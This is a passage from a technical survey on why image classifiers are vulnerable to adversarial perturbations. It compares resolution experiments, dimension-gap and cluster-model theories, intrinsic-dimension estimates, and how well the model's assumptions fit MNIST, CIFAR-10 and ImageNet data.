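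D grows 25-fold, from 12,288 at 64 pixels to 307,200 at 320 pixels, so the same l-infinity budget allows five times as much l2 change. At a budget of 16/255, the largest possible l2 length of a perturbation rises from 7.0 to 34.8. A network with the same l2 robustness at every resolution could therefore appear up to five times as fragile in this test. The experiment includes no l2 attacks, so it cannot show that l2 robustness fell.

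On the other hand, the l2 distances between the photographs also grow about fivefold, because about 25 similar pixels replace each one. A fixed l-infinity budget is equally large relative to these distances at every resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend such budgets because they keep the ratio of image size to perturbation size constant. The ImageNet result thus holds for attacks measured relative to the scale of the images, but it does not show whether successful attacks became shorter in l2 length. The l2 result for bordered MNIST digits does not have this problem, since a border changes neither the distances nor the l2 budget.

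### An explanation based on the network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the effect of resolution to the network instead of the data. They prove that the sum of the absolute values of the output gradient's entries grows as √D, while the gradient's l2 length stays the same. This holds for a single linear unit and for most standard ReLU networks with random starting weights, including convolutional ones. By this account, a higher resolution leaves the l2 length of a successful attack unchanged and shrinks its l-infinity size in proportion to 1/√D, whatever the images contain.

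To test whether this still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters for each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but after ordinary training the sum of the absolute gradients still grew as √D, and vulnerability to a fixed l-infinity attack grew with it. Strong adversarial training removed this dependence.

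Copying pixels adds dimensions without adding information, so these results also fit the dimension-gap theory. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, in 12 classes. The larger versions contained real extra detail, yet vulnerability depended on D in essentially the same way. This favours the number of inputs over the number of empty dimensions as the cause, though not decisively. If the intrinsic dimension of photographs barely rises with resolution, as Haldar and colleagues estimate, the gap also widened with resolution in this experiment.

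Enlarging images does not have to make classifiers more fragile. Suppose each pixel becomes a b-by-b block of copies, and a classifier averages each block before applying the best classifier for the original images. Averaging turns an l-infinity perturbation of size ε into one of size at most ε, and an l2 perturbation of length bε into one of length at most ε. Relative to the scale of the images, robust classification is therefore no harder at the higher resolution. If an ordinary network is more fragile on enlarged images, the cause is its design and training. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that the primary cause of susceptibility is the distribution of the data, not its dimension, and they give a class of images for which dimension and robustness have no fundamental link.

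### Four resolutions and 192 networks

The largest test of resolution is the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They shrank large images to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels per side, so that every version of an image showed the same scene. Among their datasets, VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

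For each dataset and resolution, the researchers trained four architectures in four ways: with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input before classification, and with denoising of the input before classification. They trained 192 networks in all. The attack took small gradient steps until the label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (MSE) of the perturbation, which is its squared l2 length divided by D, and found the MSE at which the attack had changed the label of 90% of the correctly classified images. They then compared the most robust of the 16 networks for each dataset and resolution.

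The table gives this MSE at the lowest and highest resolutions. The last two columns convert it to the typical change per colour value (in brightness levels out of 255) and to the l2 length.

| Dataset | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | Typical change, 64 to 400 pixels | l2 length, 64 to 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 6.6 to 1.7 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 4.5 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
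| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 2.2 to 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

Higher-resolution images are easier to attack when the perturbation is measured by MSE, but not when it is measured by l2 length. As resolution increases, the MSE needed for a successful attack falls by factors of 15, 6 and 23 in the three datasets, while the l2 length needed rises in all three. MSE is the better measure of a perturbation's size relative to the image, because the l2 distances between images grow roughly 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels.

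Some of the fall in MSE on VegSeed comes from a change of architecture, because the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet50 at the other resolutions. For the adversarially trained ResNet50 alone, the MSE falls about sixfold, as it does on Food-30. On ResynthDB, three different architectures were the most robust at different resolutions.

The networks without a defence test the theories better, because the theories concern ordinary training. If starting weights set the threshold, the l2 length should stay constant and the typical change per colour value should shrink 6.25-fold. If the cluster theorem describes the networks, the l2 length should grow with the distances between images, and the change per colour value should hardly shrink, because √(D/g) is already almost 1 at 64 pixels. On Food-30, the change per colour value shrank by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 in the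 four undefended architectures, so neither prediction is right. The comparison is rough because these networks started from weights already trained on other images, not from random ones.

Results from one of the four architectures cast doubt on the number of network inputs as the whole explanation. This architecture uses CLIP's image encoder, which needs images of 224 by 224 pixels, so every image is resized and the network has the same number of inputs for all four versions of the dataset. Yet the MSE needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier on Food-30 fell from 0.00000399 to 0.00000061. If the attack acts before the resizing, an attacker with 64 by 64 pixels can add only smooth patterns at the encoder's scale, while one with 400 by 400 pixels can also add fine ones.

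On ResynthDB, the MSE for the undefended ResNet50 fell 132-fold, so much that even the l2 length of the attack nearly halved, from 0.29 to 0.16. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues. The traces that distinguish one image generator from another may well lie in fine detail that shrinking the images destroys. If so, a higher resolution changes what the network learns as well as how many numbers it receives, which makes the effect of dimension harder to isolate.

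### MNIST in a known subspace

The cluster simulation has an exactly known signal subspace by construction, but none of these experiments gives the exact subspace for images. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) projects every MNIST image onto 28 principal components, so that the new images lie exactly in a known linear subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space. The digits remain legible, and a network with one hidden layer still classifies 92% of them correctly. Any gradient or perturbation can then be split exactly into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part.

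Bell used the split to test whether off-manifold gradients cause fragility. Let ∇ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input and P∇ its on-manifold part. Bell added the penalty

α · |∇| / |P∇|

to the training loss, where α sets its strength. The ratio is smallest, at 1, when the gradient lies entirely in the subspace. Bell trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,568 units in four ways: with this penalty, with adversarial training, with both, and with neither.

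The penalty and adversarial training both turned the gradients towards the subspace. For adversarial training, this agrees with Javanmard and Mehrabi's proof that it removes the off-manifold weights of linear classifiers. But the penalty alone made the network only slightly more robust, while adversarial training helped much more. Using both improved robustness to the single-step fast gradient sign method but not to PGD.

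This result is weak evidence that off-manifold gradients account for little of the fragility, because the penalty controls the direction of the gradient and not its length. A network can lower the ratio by increasing its on-manifold gradient, which makes on-manifold attacks easier. The penalty also applies only at the training points, and the gradient may turn away from the subspace a short distance from them, where PGD takes its later steps. Penalising the length of ∇ − P∇ would be a better test, closer to the experiment in which Melamed and colleagues shrank the off-manifold weights and made unrestricted attacks harder.

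### The set of inputs that a network accepts

Networks trained on the same images have the same D, d and g but can differ greatly in robustness. Polynomial activations and second-order optimizers both made MNIST networks more robust without changing the data. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 public CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy at an l-infinity perturbation size of 8/255 ranges from 0% to more than 70%. The dimension gap cannot explain this range, so they looked for a dimension that is a property of the network.

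They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and compute the participation ratio

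(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²,

where the λ_j are the variances of the samples along their principal components. If n directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is n.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network with 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. Across the 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. In CLIP, the perceptual manifold of a meaningless string of letters was about as large as that of "a photo of a bedroom".

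Their explanation is that a set extending in nearly every direction comes close to every image, including images of other classes. They support it with a model in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid with d_net dimensions, placed at random. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d_net)/6 + max(0, √(d_net/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. At D = 3,072, this distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid, and it falls to about 50 in their simulation when the ellipsoid has full dimension. The gap D − d_net thus has the opposite effect to the gap around the data: a wide gap around the accepted set keeps other images away from it. But a squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the largest l2 length that an attack of size 8/255 allows. The ellipsoid model alone does not produce attacks as small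 as the real ones.

The results of targeted attacks by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are consistent with the claim that every class is nearby. For the most robust Food-30 networks, the perturbation needed to force a particular wrong label was on average 1.9 times as long in l2 norm as that of an ordinary attack at 64 pixels, and only 1.6 times as long at 400 pixels.

The dimension of about 3,060 may describe the starting noise more than the network. A million images of pure uniform noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a fragile network accepts an image after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their ratio is almost as high. Similarly, for ImageNet, a million noise images would have a ratio of about 131,000, and Salvatore and colleagues report more than 130,000 for an ordinary network. A high ratio for a fragile network therefore partly reflects the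 fact that a small change is enough to alter the label, which makes its correlation with low robust accuracy less surprising than it seems.

The measure is more informative for the most robust networks, whose samples have moved far from the starting noise and vary in far fewer directions. In the classes with the lowest ratios (between 80 and 140 for one network), some samples are recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

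The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because photographs of cats are only some of the images that a person would call a cat. A person would also accept a cat photograph with faint noise in any of its 3,072 colour values, so the set of images that a person accepts also has full dimension in the strict sense. The same is true of the accepted set of any network whose probabilities vary continuously with the input, unless the set is empty. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the available directions, which depends on the sampling method.

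Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust without lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. The cluster model is a counterexample to this general claim. For two clusters with opposite means, the most robust classifier possible divides the space with a flat boundary halfway between them. The inputs that it confidently assigns to either class fill nearly half of the space and extend in all D directions. Robustness depends on how far this region is from the other cluster, and the region's dimension does not determine that distance. Robustness and lower-dimensional manifolds may still go together on natural images, but the results from the 18 networks show only a correlation. None of the networks was trained to shrink its perceptual manifold. Training one to do so could show whether robustness follows.

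## Measurements of how far image data resemble the model

The cluster model assumes that data have a low intrinsic dimension, lie on flat patches, and form tight Gaussian clusters with nearly orthogonal means. Image data fit some of these assumptions much better than others.

### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

To support the assumption of low dimension, Haldar and colleagues applied three standard estimators to MNIST and CIFAR-10.

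| Dataset | Ambient dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |

All three methods assume that the data are nearly flat within a small neighbourhood. Local PCA takes a point and its nearest neighbours, finds the principal components of this group, and counts those with substantial variance. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* gives a typical rule, which is to count every component with more than 5% of the largest component's variance.

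The other two methods compare distances. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so the higher the dimension, the more nearly equal the distances to a point's nearest neighbours. If T_i is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) at x is

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ_i ln(T_k/T_i) ]⁻¹, for i = 1, …, k − 1.

Here k is the number of neighbours, and Haldar and colleagues used five. The estimate for a dataset is the average over its points. TwoNN uses only the ratio T_2/T_1. This ratio exceeds r for a fraction r^(−d) of the points, so its median is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.047 in 15 and 1.007 in 100. In high dimensions, the estimate therefore depends on very small differences between distances.

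The methods disagree even about which dataset has the higher dimension, and the 5% rule can explain why. In CIFAR-10, the largest principal component is roughly overall brightness and holds about 29% of the variance, so another component must hold about 1.5% to count. In MNIST, the largest component holds about 10%, so another needs only 0.5%. PCA of all the images at once, with the same rule, also gives a dimension of 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10. The published "local" figures may therefore describe each dataset as a whole instead of small neighbourhoods.

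### Errors in the estimates

Methods based on neighbour distances tend to underestimate high intrinsic dimensions. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) calls MLE the standard estimator for image datasets, but notes that its underestimation grows with the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that both MLE and TwoNN drastically underestimate the dimension of manifolds known to be high-dimensional.

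The cause is a shortage of data. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) prove that their estimator converges to the true dimension for a wide class of distributions, and note that MLE does too. For small samples, they correct the estimator using Gaussian data of known dimension. For most real datasets, they tune this correction on dimensions from 10 to 40, so it may be less accurate if the true dimension is much higher.

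The cluster simulation indicates the rough size of the error because its intrinsic dimension is exactly 100. A calculation suggests that TwoNN would return roughly 40 for ten clusters of 100 training points each, and roughly 50 with 5,000 points per cluster, the size of a CIFAR-10 class. The true dimension of CIFAR-10 could therefore be well above the estimate of 32. Salvatore and colleagues treat TwoNN estimates as lower bounds for this reason.

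*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced a different method, using networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. Given a slightly noisy image, such a network computes the direction back towards the data. Close to a manifold, these directions are perpendicular to it, so counting the independent ones gives D − d. Estimates of this kind in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) range from 66 to 120 for the ten MNIST digits, several times the neighbour-based estimates. They are also uncertain, since the estimate for the digit 9 is 104, but *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 152 from earlier work. Both papers give 66 for the digit 1.

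Noise can cause the opposite error, making the estimated dimension too high. A calibration test in *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) used 500 noisy points from spheres in a 32-dimensional space. TwoNN overestimated true dimensions of 1 to 8 by factors of about 2 to 18, and gave 18.7 for a circle. If the circle has radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.013 apart before noise is added, and noise of 0.05 in each coordinate moves every point by about 0.28, so the distances between neighbours mostly reflect the noise.

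These errors affect the dimension gap much less than they affect d. If d for MNIST is between 13 and 152, g is between 632 and 771. The factor √(D/g), which determines how the gap affects off-manifold l2 attacks in the theory, varies only from 1.01 to 1.11. The cluster means have length √d, which varies from 3.6 to 12.3. So the claim that images have many unused directions is fairly reliable, but predictions that depend on d are not. Every estimate is also far below the dimensions that the fragility theorems require.

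### Classes as separate manifolds

The model gives each cluster its own flat patch, and Haldar and colleagues describe the patches together as a union of manifolds. But the patches all have the same dimension and are parallel, because the same matrix M embeds every cluster.

In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), Brown, Caterini and colleagues tested whether image classes form separate pieces. They used generative networks, which turn random noise into images. These networks are continuous functions, so one network cannot produce two separate groups of images without also producing some in between. They compared one network for a whole dataset with a set of networks, one for each class, that used the same amount of computation.

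Brown and colleagues scored generated images by Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better. Replacing a single network with a separate one for each class lowered the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Using separate networks for random groups of images raised it to 23.7 and 154.7, so the extra parameters do not explain the improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, separate networks for each class raised the score from 145.0 to 209.9. Brown and colleagues suggest this happened because each class had too few images.

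This is indirect evidence of a gap between classes, because one class may be easier to model than ten even if a few intermediate images connect the classes.

Brown and colleagues also applied MLE to each class separately and found a wide range of dimensions in every dataset except one of house numbers. The diffusion-based estimates for MNIST differ by almost a factor of two between digits. Haldar and colleagues instead describe the dimensions of CIFAR-10 classes as similar to that of the whole dataset. For the four classes they list in the main text, MLE gives estimates of 18.3 to 24.4, compared with 27.7 for the full dataset. Sample size probably explains much of this difference, because pooling the classes provides ten times as many points but cannot raise the true dimension above that of the highest-dimensional class.

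If classes differ in dimension or direction, no single projection matrix can separate on-manifold from off-manifold perturbations for every class. For example, a change that moves an image of a 1 off the manifold of 1s might be an ordinary variation among 8s.

### Curvature

Images that differ only in the position of an object lie on a curved surface. For example, a single white pixel in a black image can be in any of 28 positions along a row. Its position is a single variable, yet any two of the 28 images are orthogonal and √2 apart, however far the pixel moves. The midpoint of the straight line between two of them is an image with two gray pixels instead of one white pixel. Thicker shapes reduce this effect but do not remove it. Changing an image's brightness, by contrast, moves it along a straight line.

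Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, built image datasets for measuring curvature accurately. They re-rendered dSprites, which contains squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in scale, orientation and position, so d = 4. They also extended COIL-20, which contains photographs of 20 objects from different angles, by varying scale and image orientation, so d = 3. Both datasets have D = 4,096. Because the images form a regular grid along each factor, comparing neighbours on the grid shows how the manifold bends.

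They also computed the reach, the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. For a circle, the reach is the radius, and for two parallel planes, it is half the distance between them. On a curved manifold, an attacked image may have more than one nearest point if the perturbation is longer than the reach.

Koulakis and Seibold fitted flat patches to samples of n images, and the error shrank roughly as n^(−1/d). Halving the error takes about 16 times as many images at d = 4, and would take about a billion times as many at d = 30 if the same rate held. Real datasets are therefore far too sparse to show directly how flat the manifold of natural images is. The method works only up to four or five dimensions, and it needs images whose factors of variation are known.

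The number of directions that the whole MNIST dataset spans is further evidence of curvature. Explaining 95% of the variance takes 153 principal components, about ten times the neighbour-based estimates of d. Such a large difference suggests that the manifold bends or that the classes extend in different directions. But the difference is much smaller if the diffusion-based estimates are right.

Any such curvature limits the result of Melamed and colleagues, whose proof covers only linear subspaces.

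### Angles and distances between images

Raw photographs are far from orthogonal to one another, because colour values are never negative. In CIFAR-10 these values average about 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated photographs typically have a cosine of about 0.47²/(0.47² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.78. The cosine between the means of two classes is closer to 1, because averaging removes most of the detail. The theory of Frei and colleagues requires cosines below 0.01 for ten clusters.

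Subtracting the average image removes this shared component, but the ten class means then add up to zero. If they have equal lengths, their cosines average −1/9, which is still too large in magnitude. Ten exactly orthogonal means of equal length would have the same cosines after centring, so this failure is less serious than it looks. A network's biases can also partly compensate for a shift of all the data.

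Low effective dimension is a more fundamental obstacle. Salvatore and colleagues measured a participation ratio of about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. The cosine between two centred random vectors typically has a size of about one over the square root of this ratio, or 0.32 here. At that value, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues about near-orthogonal training points would allow only one training image. The dimension of the data must therefore be low enough to leave a wide gap but high enough for many clusters to be nearly orthogonal.

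Yang and colleagues found that the classes in the image datasets they measured are far enough apart for a robust classifier of those images to exist. The simulated clusters are also tight, with points in the same cluster about ten times closer together than points in different clusters. Photographs lack this tightness. The nearest-neighbour rule would be almost perfect on the simulated clusters, and it classifies well over 90% of MNIST digits correctly from raw pixels, but fewer than half of CIFAR-10 photographs. A photograph is far from images of other classes because it is far from nearly all images, including those of its own class.

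This weakens the earlier argument that a modest training sample is enough for robust classification, because that argument relies on tight clusters. There may be a robust classifier for photographs that no method could find from 50,000 examples. If so, a trained network's fragility is weaker evidence that training selected a bad network from those that fit the data.

Pixel values are not Gaussian, because they are bounded and most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly black. Under the model, the midpoint of two points in a cluster is at least as likely as an ordinary member of the cluster, but the midpoint of two cat photographs usually looks like a double exposure.

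### Gaussian clusters in feature space

Learned features can fit the cluster model much better. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that CIFAR-10 images of each class map to points near a low-dimensional subspace, and that the subspaces of different classes tend to be orthogonal. They also applied Mardia's test, which compares the asymmetry and tails of a distribution with those of a Gaussian. Every class in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed the test.

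However, they trained the features to have these properties. They kept a pretrained image encoder fixed and added layers on top, using a loss that promotes a separate subspace for each class and a penalty that evens out the variance within each class. For ImageNet, they also penalized the difference between each class and a Gaussian. The results show that training can produce this structure, but not that ordinary networks have it.

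The normality test is also hard to interpret. The paper reports average "scores" of 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and 0.014 for ImageNet without defining them. If these were p-values, averages this low would mean that at least one class in each dataset failed at the usual 5% level, yet every class is reported to pass. Either the scores measure something else or the test used a different threshold. The 1,000 ImageNet classes also cannot all be orthogonal to one another, because the features have only 128 dimensions.

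Features can become better separated without becoming flatter. Koulakis and Seibold measured the geometry of their image manifolds at each layer of a β-VAE, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The classes were further apart in layers closer to the compressed representation, but in deeper layers curvature increased and the reach shrank, so the manifolds came closer to intersecting themselves. This network learned without labels, so a classifier may behave differently.

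Schulte and Rügamer give a reason to distrust estimates of the intrinsic dimension of network features. Almost all common network layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and such functions cannot raise intrinsic dimension. Yet published estimates typically rise in the early layers and fall in later ones, so they must be measuring something else. They closely follow an entropy measure of how evenly variance spreads over linear directions. A low estimate in the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the features are low-dimensional.

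On balance, the cluster model describes the input to a network's last layers better than it describes pixels, at least when training encourages clusters. The feature-averaging experiments of Li and colleagues on pretrained features support this. But attackers change pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far a small change in the image moves the features. A theorem about clustered features can therefore explain fragility that arises in the final classifier, but not in the layers before it.

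### A result that did not transfer

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, gives an example of a conclusion from Gaussian data that fails on photographs. The Gaussian data have two balanced classes with means μ and −μ, where every coordinate of μ equals the same positive number m. A linear classifier trains on l-infinity perturbations of size ε. If ε exceeds m, an attacker can push a typical point across the best boundary between the classes, so the training data look mislabeled, but the classifier can still learn.

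With a linear loss and step size η, each training step changes a weight by

η(y x_j − ε sign(θ_j)).

On average, a positive weight falls by η(ε − m) and a negative one rises by η(ε + m). The weight keeps crossing zero, but it rises faster than it falls, so it is positive for a fraction (ε + m)/(2ε) of the steps, which is 83% for ε = 1.5m and 52.5% for ε = 20m. If all the weights are positive, the classifier is highly accurate on unperturbed data.

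In simulations with 100 dimensions, the classifier reached perfect test accuracy for ε up to 4m. At ε = 10m, accuracy averaged between 80% and 90% with two of the three loss functions and fluctuated between 0% and 100% with the third.

Hayes then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At l-infinity perturbation sizes of 127/255 and 255/255, test accuracy never exceeded 10%, the level of random guessing. A perturbation of 127/255 can turn any photograph almost uniformly grey.

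The difference follows from the formula for the weights. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation depends only on the weights and the label, so it adds a penalty to the loss but does not change the data's contribution, y x_j. For a deep network, the perturbation can depend on the image and erase the information in it.

The experiment changes the data and the classifier at the same time, so it does not show that the Gaussian data caused the result. Testing a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet on the Gaussian classes would separate the two causes. Hayes also measured accuracy on clean images and made no claim about the robustness of the trained classifiers.

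One defense of simple models is that they only need to isolate a mechanism. A single example is enough to prove that training can select a fragile network when a robust one exists, and that example does not have to look like a photograph. Researchers can then test the mechanism on real images. For instance, if the mechanism is feature averaging, finer labels should increase robustness, and Li and colleagues found that they did.

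This defence applies to claims that a mechanism exists, but not to claims that it matters for images. It also does not justify applying numerical predictions, such as an attack size proportional to √(d/k), to images that violate the assumptions behind them. In the case Hayes describes, the mechanism depends on a perturbation that is the same for every point with a given label. A deep network does not meet that condition, so there was no reason to expect the result to transfer.

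### Assumptions and the conclusions that depend on them

| Assumption | Evidence from images | Conclusions at risk if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension far below D | Well supported, although estimates for MNIST range from 13 to 152 | That off-manifold directions exist in large numbers; any prediction that depends on the value of d |
| Flat patches | False for changes of position; unmeasured for natural photographs | The exact on-manifold and off-manifold split; the proof that off-manifold weights never change |
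| Same dimension and directions for every cluster | Estimates differ between classes, by almost a factor of two for MNIST digits | The use of one projection matrix for all classes |
| Nearly orthogonal means | False for raw pixels; holds approximately for some features trained to have it | The fragility theorems for KKT networks; attack sizes of order √(d/k) |
| Well-separated classes | Supported for the images in several datasets | The existence of an accurate and robust classifier |
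| Tight clusters | Roughly true for MNIST; false for CIFAR-10 pixels | That a modest training sample is enough for robust classification |
| Gaussian noise | False for pixels; trained features passed one test | Exact formulas for the best classifier and its robust error |
| A linear or two-layer classifier | Image classifiers are much deeper | Results that depend on how the worst perturbation varies between inputs, as in the example by Hayes |
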